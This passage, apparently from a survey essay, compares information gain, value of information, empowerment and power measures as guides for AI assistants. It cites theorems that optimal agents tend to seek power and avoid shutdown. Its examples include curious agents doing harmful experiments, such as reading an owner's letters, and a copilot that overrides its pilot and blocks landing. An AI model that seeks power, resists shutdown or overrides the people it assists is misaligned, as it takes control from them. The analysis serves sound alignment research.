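where o is what the assistant observes after acting and E is the average over everything it might observe. Suppose a robot thinks a switch is equally likely to control the hall lamp or the kitchen lamp. Its uncertainty is 1 bit, and pressing the switch removes it, so the first press has an information gain of 1 bit. A second press has none.

The unknown θ can be a fact about the world, such as which lamp the switch controls, or about a person, such as which lamp they would like on. Researchers call learning about either one information gain, but a robot can learn everything about the switch without learning whether anyone wants more light.

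### Rewards for curiosity

In many games, a learning agent earns nothing until it has done a long series of things right, so researchers often add a reward for curiosity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments using only this reward. Each agent predicted what it would see after its next action, and its reward was the squared error of that prediction. They ran two versions on all 48 Atari games, and the better one scored higher than random play in 75% of them, although the agents never received the score. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents also learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

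Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked so well because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the curious agents benefited from the designers' knowledge of what players enjoy. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the agents could do worse than random play.

Prediction error also has a flaw called the *noisy TV* problem. Suppose a remote control switches a television to one of eight channels at random. The agent can't learn to predict the channel, however long it practises, so every press remains equally surprising, at 3 bits on average. Burda and colleagues put a television like this in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward in the last room. Before they added the television, agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The television drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, though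 some still learned to reach the reward after much longer training.

The problem predates the experiment. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it emerged in Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, and the first solution was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. An agent watching the television would then get no reward, because its prediction error never falls.

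Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, rewarded the reduction of uncertainty more directly. Their agent has a probability distribution over possible models of how the world works, and its reward at each step is

r′ = r + η · D(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs),

where r is the task reward and η is a weight. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the latest observation moved the agent's beliefs. Averaged over the possible observations, it equals the information gain. An agent that already knows the eight channels are equally likely learns nothing from another press and gets no bonus for it. In tasks where the agent earned nothing until it succeeded, such as driving a car out of a valley, agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal. Agents with the VIME bonus did much better.

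In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter made learning the agent's only goal. Their idealised agent initially treats every environment a computer could simulate as possible, and acts to learn as much as it can about which one it is in. They proved that it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, and that it doesn't mistake noise for information. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the AI research institute MIRI, Orseau said that an earlier version of the agent might have stared at a detuned television forever. He also said that knowledge has an advantage over ordinary rewards, because an agent can tamper with the source of its reward but can't plant new knowledge for itself to find, since it already knows what it would plant.

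### Harmful experiments

An agent that ignores the television can still do harm in order to learn, because information gain doesn't account for the harm. A robot that has never seen a vase break can learn something by dropping one, and it can learn a great deal about its owner by reading their letters.

Orseau and colleagues showed that their agent avoids inescapable traps, since an agent stuck in one can't learn much more. But this protects only the agent's own opportunities to learn. If the agent has nothing left to learn from an intact vase, it loses nothing by smashing it. The agent also has no reason to use its knowledge for anyone's benefit. In a grid world described in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), an agent of this kind moved at random once it had nothing left to learn. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone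 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

Giving the agent an ordinary reward as well doesn't necessarily make its experiments safe. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible from their current situation, in any world a computer could simulate. They proved that, for such an agent, every event eventually either happens or goes out of reach, including the agent's own destruction. For anything the agent could try, there is a possible world where trying it once more brings the highest reward forever. The agent has to do well in that world too and can't rule it out without trying, so it tries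 everything again and again. The proof assumes that the real world offers no such endless reward.

Two of the agents they discuss explore in bursts, seeking information during each burst just as the agent of Orseau and colleagues does. The result need not apply to an agent that weighs the likely benefit of an experiment against its risk, because such an agent may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor. The expected information gain determines how likely the agent is to hand over control, which it does less and less as it learns, but the mentor decides what to try.

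### How people explore

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared several measures with what people do when nobody gives them a goal. They let 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes, and scored exploration mainly by achievements, such as building tools. Players with more achievements tended to visit a wider variety of states and to have more empowerment, but they did not consistently have more information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this is because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing.

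The study is small, and its result depends on how it calculated the measures. It estimated information gain by counting how often a player had tried each action in each state, so first tries of useless and useful actions counted equally. It added up empowerment over all the states in a player's record and treated untried actions as giving little control, so players who explored more would tend to have more empowerment anyway.

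In both people and artificial agents, the variety of states rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so new experiences may be a better guide early on and control a better one later. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) points out that an agent needs a model of the world to calculate empowerment, and that seeking information improves this model. An assistant could therefore use curiosity to learn which of its actions would give a person more control, but it still wouldn't know what the person wanted to do with that control.

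### What an answer is worth

An assistant can also seek information about what the person wants, most simply by asking. But it can't tell which question to ask from the number of bits each answer would provide. Suppose it is planning dinner for a guest who has a 1% chance of having a peanut allergy. Asking about the allergy yields 0.08 bits on average. The guest is equally likely to prefer rice or noodles, so asking about that yields one bit. An assistant that maximises information gain would ask about rice or noodles first, even though asking about the allergy might save the guest's life.

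Decision theorists use a different measure, the *value of information*. It compares the best result the assistant can expect with the answer and without it:

VoI(q) = Σᵧ P(y) · maxₐ E[U(a, θ) | y] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

Here y ranges over the possible answers to question q, and a over the actions the assistant could take. The *utility* U(a, θ) is how good action a is for a person whose wants or needs are θ.

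Suppose one guest in 100 has a peanut allergy. A dish with peanuts is worth 10 to a guest without the allergy and −500 to a guest with it, while a plain dish is worth 4 to either. If the assistant can't ask about allergies, it does best to serve everyone the peanut dish, for an average of 4.9. If it can ask, it can serve the plain dish to guests with the allergy and the peanut dish to the others, for an average of 9.94. Asking is therefore worth 5.04. If a guest is equally likely to prefer rice or noodles, and the favourite is worth 10 and the other 9, asking which they prefer is worth only 0.5.

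If the reaction were ten times as bad, at −5,000, an assistant that couldn't ask would avoid peanuts altogether. The question would then be worth 5.94, entirely because it would let guests without the allergy have the better dish. It would no longer save any lives. A question that can't change what the assistant does is worth nothing, however many bits it yields. For example, learning which of eight colours the guest likes best may yield 3 bits, but it won't affect which dish the assistant chooses.

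Information gain leaves out the utilities in the formula, which are information about what people want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that information gain is the special case in which the only reward is certainty. The value of a question equals its information gain if U is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the person's true intention and there is no penalty for asking.

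They also prove that a free answer can't lower the result that an ideal assistant expects, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. The proof assumes that asking changes only what the assistant knows, which isn't always true. For example, asking someone whether they would like a surprise party also spoils the surprise.

### Assistants that ask questions

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on language models. Before each question, the model estimates how likely each possible intention is, imagines the possible answers, and works out how much each answer would improve its final choice. It asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

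One test combined guessing an animal from a list of 100 with diagnosing one of 15 diseases. If all the candidates were equally likely, identifying the animal would provide 6.6 bits of information and identifying the disease only 3.9. But a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, so it made sense to keep asking about the disease for longer. Across this test and tasks in flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition.

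It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 on the combined test, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. The formula rules out any question whose penalty exceeds its estimated value, so the model's estimates were probably at fault. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

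Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the value of information directly with information gain. Their assistants answered ambiguous questions and could first ask what the user meant. A language model played the user, and another judged the answers from 0 to 1. For scale, an assistant that saw the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.62. These are the results for the small model Llama 3.1 8B:

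| Setting | Value of information | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages only | 0.54 with 1.9 questions | 0.53 with 2.0 questions |
| Long messages allowed | 0.55 with 5.6 questions | 0.54 with 9.1 questions |
| User can correct the answer, best result | 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections | 0.58 with 6.9 questions and corrections |

Both assistants gave about equally good answers, so the main advantage of using the value of information was that the user had to do less. The assistant that maximised information gain kept asking questions after the user's replies had stopped helping. When users could correct a wrong answer, the assistant that used the value of information often answered at once and waited to see whether they objected. Longer reasoning did not replace calculating the value of information. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when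 it had no explicit method for deciding whether to ask.

The gains were larger in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant cooked for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with about 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. But it had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied 49.5%, so about half of its lead came from knowing what other people want. The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't account for people getting tired of questions or resenting them.

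Real users may also want to keep some things private. Dong and colleagues warn that clarifying questions can draw out sensitive information, such as medical symptoms. Information gain is high for such questions whenever the answers are hard to predict. The value of information can account for privacy only if the penalty for asking a question depends on what it asks. Dong and colleagues gave every question the same penalty, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues based the penalty on the number of words or used a small fixed one. To set a penalty that reflects privacy, the assistant would have to know what the person minds discussing.

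Information gain is therefore a means of learning what a person wants, and it can't replace that knowledge. It works well only when all mistakes are about equally bad, and someone has to know in advance that they are. The value of information removes this restriction, but the assistant then needs to know what people might want and how much each mistake would matter to them. In the guessing test, the researchers supplied the values of 1 and 10. In the kitchen, a language model generated preferences the user might have, based on what it had learned about other people. Before an assistant asks a guest about allergies, it needs to know that an allergic reaction is much worse than a dull dinner, but not whether this guest has an allergy.

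## Does help with most goals help with the real one?

An assistant that widens or protects someone's options without knowing their goal relies on an assumption. Turner states it openly for AUP, as the hope that an agent which stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one. For an assistant that widens a person's options, the full argument has four premises:

1. Most goals are easier to achieve with more options.
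2. The person's goal resembles a typical one.
3. The person has a long time in which to use the options.
4. The person uses options well, and having them costs nothing.

If all four hold, widening the person's options will probably help them.

How much the second premise matters depends on the choice the assistant faces. Suppose it can open door C or leave it shut, and nothing else changes. By the fourth premise, opening the door can't hurt anyone, whatever they want, because they can ignore it. Kreps's second axiom makes the same assumption about menus. But if the assistant has time to open either door C or both D and E, but not all three, someone who wants C loses if it opens the other two. Counting doors is then a good guide only if people are about as likely to want one room as another.

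### Why most goals favour more options

The first premise comes from research on AI risk, where it is used as a warning. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals would benefit from pursuing the same intermediate goals. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom are its best-known advocates. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists self-preservation, resources, information and keeping one's options open among the proposed examples, and treats most of them as forms of seeking power.

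Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into theorems. They measured the power that a state gives an agent by the best result the agent could get from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

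Suppose each room in a house is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. Someone locked in one room can expect 1/2 per step. Someone who can choose the better of two rooms and stay there can expect 2/3, and someone who can choose the best of three can expect 3/4. Like Kreps's formula, POWER finds the best option under each possible taste and then combines the results.

POWER therefore depends on which reward functions are likely. If everyone wanted to be in the locked room, the person inside would have as much POWER as possible. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds regardless of which reward functions are likely, so they took a reward function, shuffled which state gets which reward, and counted how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

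Suppose an agent can turn left, into one room where it will stay, or right, where it can choose between two rooms. The three rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The best room is on the right in four of the six possible orders. The proof pairs each order in which left is best with one in which right is best, by swapping the left room's reward with that of the same room on the right each time. At least half of the orders must therefore favour turning right, and the second room on the right makes this a majority.

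The general theorem requires that the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures available after the other, and that the agent can't reach either set any other way. Under those conditions, it holds for any discount factor. Another theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, and compares the places where they could settle. If being shut down is one of ten such places, and all ten have different rewards, staying on is best in nine tenths of the ways to shuffle those rewards.

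The paper is about AI systems that might resist being shut down. Applying it to assistance means treating the person as the agent and letting the assistant choose the state from which the person acts. If one state offers a copy of everything another offers, the person can do at least as well in the first state under at least half of the shuffled goals. This assumes that the person can find and use the best option. Turner and colleagues note that following some policy would lead anyone to pick the winning lottery ticket, though nobody can win at will.

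A state with more power can also be the wrong choice for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, one action keeps three final places within reach, while another leads more directly to two of the three. With random rewards, the first action leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is best for only the third of reward functions that rank the extra place highest. An assistant that maximised average power would choose the first action for everyone, although it is a detour for the other two thirds of reward functions.

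POWER and empowerment can also differ as measures of control. Suppose a person eats one of two lunches and later one of two dinners. In one house the choice of lunch fixes the dinner, and in another the person chooses each meal separately. If the state at dinner time doesn't record what the person had for lunch, empowerment is 1 bit at either meal in both houses. POWER is higher in the second house, because someone who cares about both meals can get the better one each time.

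The theorems cover only agents that choose perfectly. Turner's thesis extends them to many other ways of making decisions, and shows that the share of cases favouring power grows as more power is at stake. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), even the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, a sceptic about instrumental convergence, accepts a weak version of the premise. He argues that random desires bias an agent's choices without guaranteeing them. One of these biases is towards choices that leave more choices later, but he gives no better than even odds that such an agent would act to protect its own survival. The first premise has good support as a claim about random goals.

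### Random goals and real people

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these theorems do not show that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. One of Thorstad's objections is that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help most people with their goals, but few of them would rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. This objection does not affect assistance, which relies only on the claim that power would help people achieve their goals, because a person can benefit from an option they would not have gone out of their way to get.

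Another of Thorstad's objections applies to the second premise. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. That doesn't mean the person could easily have been a criminal, because people acquire their values through upbringing and learning, not by shuffling. If an assistant used the same count to decide whether to offer someone the one kind act or the three crimes, it would offer the crimes.

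Turner and colleagues acknowledge that by "most" they mean a plain count of the shuffled versions, some of which may be much more likely than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Without any information about which reward functions are more likely, they think one should expect a reward function to favour power when the conditions of the theorems hold. But an assistant usually knows something about what people want.

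The second premise can also fail when nobody wants anything bad. Suppose a person is in room A, the door to room B is shut, and a robot has time either to open the door or to give the person control of a lamp with 1,024 settings. Opening the door increases the number of places the person can reach from one to two, which adds 1 bit of empowerment. The lamp works independently of everything else, so it adds log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits however many rooms the person can reach, and a robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses it.

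Counting goals gives the same answer. The house has 2,048 states, one for each combination of room and lamp setting. Someone who only wants to be in room B gets a reward of 1 in the 1,024 states with room B and 0 in the others. Shuffling these rewards mostly produces strange goals, such as being in room A with the lamp at setting 3, 17 or 950, or in room B with it at 8 or 41. With the lamp, the person can achieve every goal that has at least one reward in room A, which is all of them except the original goal of being in room B. Opening the door would let the person achieve that goal, but only about three quarters of the shuffled ones.

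The robot with the lamp can therefore help with every shuffled goal except the one the person has. Empowerment can reward control that serves no goal, as with the board of useless switches described by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. Averaging over goals doesn't correct this if the goals are random combinations of states, because most such goals depend on the lamp.

Thorstad makes a similar point with an imaginary place called Dreamland. It replaces the single state in which an AI system is shut down with a large network of states in which the system does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it abandons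 the counting argument, because if the agent values similar states similarly, the number of states no longer indicates how attractive they are.

The same reply would solve the lamp problem. A designer could treat all the lamp's settings as one, so that only the rooms count, and the robot would then open the door. But, as with the red and blue buses, the designer would have to know which differences matter to people.

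The second premise is therefore most plausible when someone has already chosen a description in which each difference matters about equally, as in Du and colleagues' grid. Many real goals also have something in common, which is why Rawls's primary goods are useful to nearly everyone. But this is a fact about people that doesn't follow from a count of reward functions.

### From empowerment to reward

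*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a theorem that connects a person's effective empowerment, ℰ, with how well the person does:

√ℰ ≤ (β/e) · J

A person's average reward over all the goals they might have, J, is at least (e/β) · √ℰ. J is on a scale from 0 to 1, ℰ is effective empowerment, e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well, as in the model of noisy rationality. If β is about 5.4, or twice e, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.25, and an effective empowerment of 1 guarantees at least 0.5.

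The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- A goal divides a fixed total of reward among the states, and every division is equally likely.
- The person and the robot can behave in a way that gives every state some chance of coming about.
- The person is noisily rational and takes the robot's behaviour into account.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1.

The proof considers a future so distant that the person's current actions no longer affect where they end up. Those actions still carry information about that future, but only because they reveal the person's goal, which continues to guide them. Effective empowerment therefore can't exceed the information their actions give about the goal. A noisily rational person reveals much about their goal only when some actions serve it clearly better than others, so there must be reward to gain.

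The published proof includes a step that doesn't hold in general. The difference in value between the best and worst actions limits how much information the person's choice reveals about the goal, but the proof replaces this difference with the person's average reward, which can be smaller. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 to the person and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the better one, and β is 1. The person picks the better action 73% of the time. Their choice reveals 0.11 units of information about the goal, using natural logarithms, whereas the proof's limit would be 0.07. The theorem may need a different constant or a further condition.

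Even if the theorem is correct, it guarantees only a minimum average reward, and the actual average can fall while that minimum rises. For example, with β at 5.4, a robot could raise effective empowerment from 0.25 to 1 while the average reward fell from 0.8 to 0.6, which is still above the new minimum of 0.5. The assumption that present actions stop mattering also fails for irreversible actions, such as locking someone in a room permanently.

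The main limitation is that J averages over goals. The assumption about dividing reward is a very strong version of the second premise. In the house with the lamp, it treats all 2,048 combinations of room and setting as equally likely to matter, so the theorem's average person cares a great deal about the lamp. The theorem guarantees nothing to a particular person who wants to be in room B. The paper also allows J to average over people with different goals, so some people may lose while the average rises.

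According to the paper, other distributions of goals would also work, but they would need a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want. A robot could calculate this term without knowing what a particular person wants today. But it would still have to know what people tend to want, which is the kind of information empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Taking the long view

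In 2022 the writer Jacob Cannell defended the boldest version of the argument, which relies mainly on the third premise. Cannell argued that a safe AI system needs no detailed model of human values and should simply empower people, because plans for nearly all long-term goals begin the same way, by gaining knowledge, health, wealth and influence. The further ahead people plan, the closer the best plan for their own goal comes to the one that gives them the most power. Values may also change greatly over the centuries, so fixing today's values in a machine would be risky, while power would remain useful for whatever people came to want.

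A simple example supports part of this. Suppose a person can use one room, and a robot can fetch a key that opens ten more. Each room is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 per step. Fetching the key takes five steps, during which the person gets nothing. The person can expect 1/2 per step with one room, and 11/12 with the best of eleven. Over ten steps, fetching the key reduces their expected total from 5 to about 4.6. Over eleven steps it makes no difference, and over a hundred it raises the total from 50 to about 87. The robot therefore has to know how long the person will stay, and if the stay is long, fetching the key is right for most random goals.

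But once the person has the key, different goals lead to different rooms. The theorems imply that most goals favour having a choice of rooms, but not that people want the same room or would stay in the corridor forever to keep every room available. Someone with more time can prepare for longer, but the preparation is useful only if they eventually choose a room.

Cannell's critics objected that a system that maximised a person's power would have them become rich and never spend anything. Cannell accepted that a long horizon favours saving, but argued that most spending exchanges one kind of power for another. A dinner with friends, for example, costs money but strengthens friendships. But Cannell conceded that an expensive meal at home alone gives up power for pleasure. One could give the system a shorter horizon, but critics replied that the right length is hard to choose, because the system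 neglects the future if the horizon is too short and hoards if it is too long.

Some choices are valuable because they commit a person to something. Critics mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, all of whom willingly give up most of their options for a while. Critics also pointed to the copilot in Du and colleagues' experiment, which hovered when the weight on empowerment was too high. Cannell answered that the game was too short to be a fair test, and that a real pilot with limited fuel and a life to return to would have more options after landing. This is a good answer for the pilot, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to make a choice that permanently reduces their options.

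The hardest case was someone who decides, after a very long life, that they want to die. Cannell expected that a system maximising this person's power would oppose the decision, and thought that any system faithful to people's considered wishes would oppose it too. One critic replied that several countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the right choice. They disagreed about what the person really wants, and a measure of power can't settle that.

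Cannell argued that evolution gave people curiosity, a desire for status and a love of fun because these lead to power, which helped their ancestors have children. Critics replied that even if these desires evolved for that reason, people still want fun for its own sake, and a system that pursued only people's power would drop fun whenever it didn't add to that power. Such a system might even do best by persuading people to want only power. Cannell thought the system would gain more by improving its own abilities, and that it would have to preserve people's identities because otherwise the power would no longer be theirs.

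Cannell eventually narrowed the claim, so that empowerment would cover only what people want in the long term. The system would learn their short-term wants in other ways, which Cannell expected to be much easier. This is a large concession for an assistant, because most requests concern the near future, such as what to eat or which room to go to. Even in the long term, two people with the same wealth and influence may want very different futures, and those differences matter more as an assistant helps them gain power.

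### One decision under four measures

A person stands in a hall with four doors. The doors to a bed and a desk are open, and those to a garden and a cellar are shut. A robot believes that the person wants the desk with probability 0.7 and the bed with probability 0.3. Getting to the right place is worth 1 to the person. Walking there costs 0.1, and answering a question costs 0.05. The robot can do one of the following:

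- **Wait.** The person walks to the right place, for a result of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
- **Open all the doors.** The person still walks to the bed or the desk, so the result is again 0.9.
- **Carry the person to the desk and lock the door.** The person doesn't have to walk but can't leave again. This is right 70% of the time and worth nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.7.
- **Ask, then escort.** The robot asks where the person wants to go and carries them there, for a result of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

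Empowerment depends only on how many places the person could end up in. Waiting leaves two, or 1 bit, and opening all the doors leaves four, or 2 bits. In the locked room the person has no choice left, so empowerment is 0.

For AUP, suppose each place has one auxiliary goal, which is to have the person there, and each goal is worth 0.9 raised to the number of steps the robot needs to achieve it. If the robot waits, the bed and desk goals each take one step and are worth 0.9. The garden and cellar goals each take two steps, because the robot has to open a door first, and are worth 0.81. The total is 3.42. Opening the doors raises the garden and cellar goals to 0.9 each, a total change of 0.18, so the penalty before weighting is 0.18/3.42 = 0.053. Carrying the person to the desk raises that goal to 1 and reduces the other three to 0, for a total change of 2.62 and a penalty of 0.766.

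Asking has an information gain of 0.88 bits, which is all of the robot's uncertainty about the goal. The robot learns nothing from its other actions before the person moves.

Now suppose the person has hurt a knee, so walking carries a penalty of 0.5. They have also mentioned some work to finish, so the robot is 99% sure they want the desk. The table compares the two cases. When the robot asks, the measures apply after the person answers and before the robot carries the person anywhere.

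| Robot's action | Result at first | Result with the hurt knee | Empowerment | AUP penalty | Reversible | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Open all doors | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 bits | 0.053 | Yes | 0 |
| Carry to desk and lock | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0 bits | 0.766 | No | 0 |
| Ask, then escort | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 bit | 0 | Yes | 0.88 bits at first, then 0.08 |

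At first, the measures do reasonably well. Empowerment, AUP and reversibility all count against locking the person in, which is the worst choice. Empowerment favours opening the garden and the cellar, which is harmless but useless. AUP and reversibility allow the robot to ask but give it no reason to prefer asking to waiting. Only information gain favours asking, the best action, and it would do so however much the question bothered the person. If answering made the person 0.3 worse off, asking would be worth only 0.7, but the information gain would still be 0.88 bits.

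With the hurt knee, carrying the person to the desk is best, but none of the measures favours it. Empowerment, the AUP penalty and reversibility are unchanged, because their formulas include neither how hard it is to walk nor the chance that the person wants the desk. A robot that maximised empowerment would open the cellar and leave the person to limp to the desk, which scores 0.5. Information gain still favours asking, which scores 0.95, slightly worse than the 0.99 for carrying.

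In this house, carrying is best when the robot is more than 95% sure that the desk is the person's goal and the effort of walking outweighs the chance that the robot is wrong. To apply this rule, the robot has to estimate the person's goal and how hard it is for them to walk.

The result also depends on how bad a mistake would be. So far, being locked in the wrong room has counted as 0. If it were as bad as −10, carrying would be worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 on average, and asking would again be better. A cautious measure would then correctly penalize the locked door. But the robot can't tell which case it faces without knowing how much the person minds being locked in.

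## When more options make worse help

The robot that opened the cellar for someone with a hurt knee did not help, but it did no harm. An assistant that tries to increase people's options can also hinder them or other people. Some of the known cases come from experiments or real use of chatbots. Others are imagined, and show what a measure would reward but not how often an assistant would act on it.

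### Options that have to be spent

This happened with the copilot that Du and colleagues trained for Lunar Lander. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered, tended to override the pilot, and could prevent landing altogether.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose landing earns a reward of 100 and ends the game, while hovering earns an empowerment score of 2 per step for up to 1,000 steps. If the empowerment score has a weight of 0.001, hovering to the end adds 2 to the reward, so the copilot does better to land. If the weight is 0.1, hovering adds 200, so staying in the air is better than landing at once.

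The empowerment bonus was partly at fault, because it rewarded variety in where the craft could end up, whether or not the pilot controlled the outcome. If a copilot overrides every input, the pilot's true empowerment is 0, however many places the craft could go. A copilot that maximised the pilot's true empowerment would leave the pilot in control for most of the flight. But the copilot would still have a reason to prevent the landing, because the pilot controls nothing once the game is over.

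Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and kept 0.001, which performed best. They could recognise good performance only because they knew that the pilots wanted to land. Even at this weight, participants' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters. Most participants could manage with less control because the slower craft was easier to steer to the flags.

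*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives an imagined example of this problem. A family that decides to have a child will have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, so an assistant that maximised the family's empowerment might obstruct the decision. A child also brings new things to do, so whether the total rises or falls depends on how finely one describes family life and how far ahead one looks. The assistant could settle both questions and still not know whether the couple want a child. Encouraging them to wait would not be safe either. Waiting keeps both choices open at first, but fertility declines with age, so a long enough wait removes the option of having a child.

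### Options that people misuse

Standard empowerment can't fall when someone gains a dangerous option, because the person could always choose not to use it. Access to a deadly drug may even raise the score, because death is one more outcome the person can bring about.

Cannell's critics pointed out that people put fences at the top of stairs, restrict the sale of dangerous drugs and design electrical sockets that cover live wires. Each of these limits what people can do, and most people are glad of it. Cannell replied that such limits increase empowerment in the long run, since death, disability and addiction remove far more options than the limits do. By the same reasoning, people who bind themselves never to take an addictive drug may gain options overall.

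This reply works if the assistant adds up the empowerment a person is likely to have over time, given what they will probably do. Suppose someone has 3 bits of empowerment a day for the next 1,000 days. A cliff path would raise this to 3.2 bits a day, but with a 10% chance of a fatal fall on the first day. The expected total is 3,000 bits without the path and 0.9 × 3,200 = 2,880 bits with it, so the assistant should close the path. If the chance of a fall were 5%, the expected total with the path would be 3,040 bits, and the assistant should leave it open.

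To make this calculation, the assistant has to predict people's mistakes. One critic argued that modelling human irrationality involves most of the difficulty of learning what people want. Cannell answered that the assistant can rely on its own better understanding of the world. For example, an assistant that foresees a small child falling will put up a fence, even though the child doesn't know what the fence is for.

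That is the right result for the child, but the calculation gives the same result for an experienced climber who knows and accepts the same risk. The assistant can treat the two differently only if it can tell a mistake from a choice, which depends on what the person wants. Addiction raises the same difficulty. Effective empowerment falls as behaviour becomes predictable, so it would fall in a similar way for someone whose days come to revolve around a drug and for someone who happily spends every day in the garden.

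*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a different measure of people's power. The paper predicts, from theory rather than observation, that a robot using this measure would weigh what someone gains from having the means of self-harm against the power they might later lose.

Cannell also used an imagined case to argue that an assistant should oppose someone's wish to die. A cosmic ray damages the brain of a happy man, Bob, and makes him suicidal. The earlier Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure if there was one. This is a good reason to treat the damage, but it depends on what Bob wants. Empowerment doesn't distinguish his wish to die from that of a dying patient who has no prospect of a cure and has thought about the decision for months, because death leaves both without options.

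People in acute distress turn to AI systems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with the chatbot Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. This category includes people in acute crisis or imminent danger. They argue that in such cases immediate safety should come before empowerment, because an assistant focused on empowerment might delay urgently needed help.

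### Menus that are too long

Harmless options can also make help worse if choosing among them is a burden. In an experiment from 2000, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table of exotic jams in an upscale grocery store. More shoppers came to the table when it held 24 jams than when it held six. But 30% of those who saw six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. Empowerment still rises by 2 bits when the number of jams goes from six to 24, whoever is shopping.

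Iyengar and Lepper also asked people to choose from either six or 30 exotic chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating, and they were less satisfied with their chocolate (5.5 versus 6.3 out of 7). Only 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those who chose from six.

Other researchers found similar effects with pens, coffee and gift boxes, but several attempts to repeat the original results failed, including one with jams in a German supermarket and others with chocolates and jelly beans. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, therefore combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged seven options and the large ones 34. Across 63 comparisons, the average effect of a larger menu on people's satisfaction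 or willingness to choose was almost zero.

Results varied a lot around that average, with larger menus helping in some experiments and doing harm in others. Scheibehenne and colleagues identified conditions that seem necessary for choice overload, such as people having no clear favourite beforehand and no option being obviously better than the rest. But they found no set of conditions that reliably produced overload.

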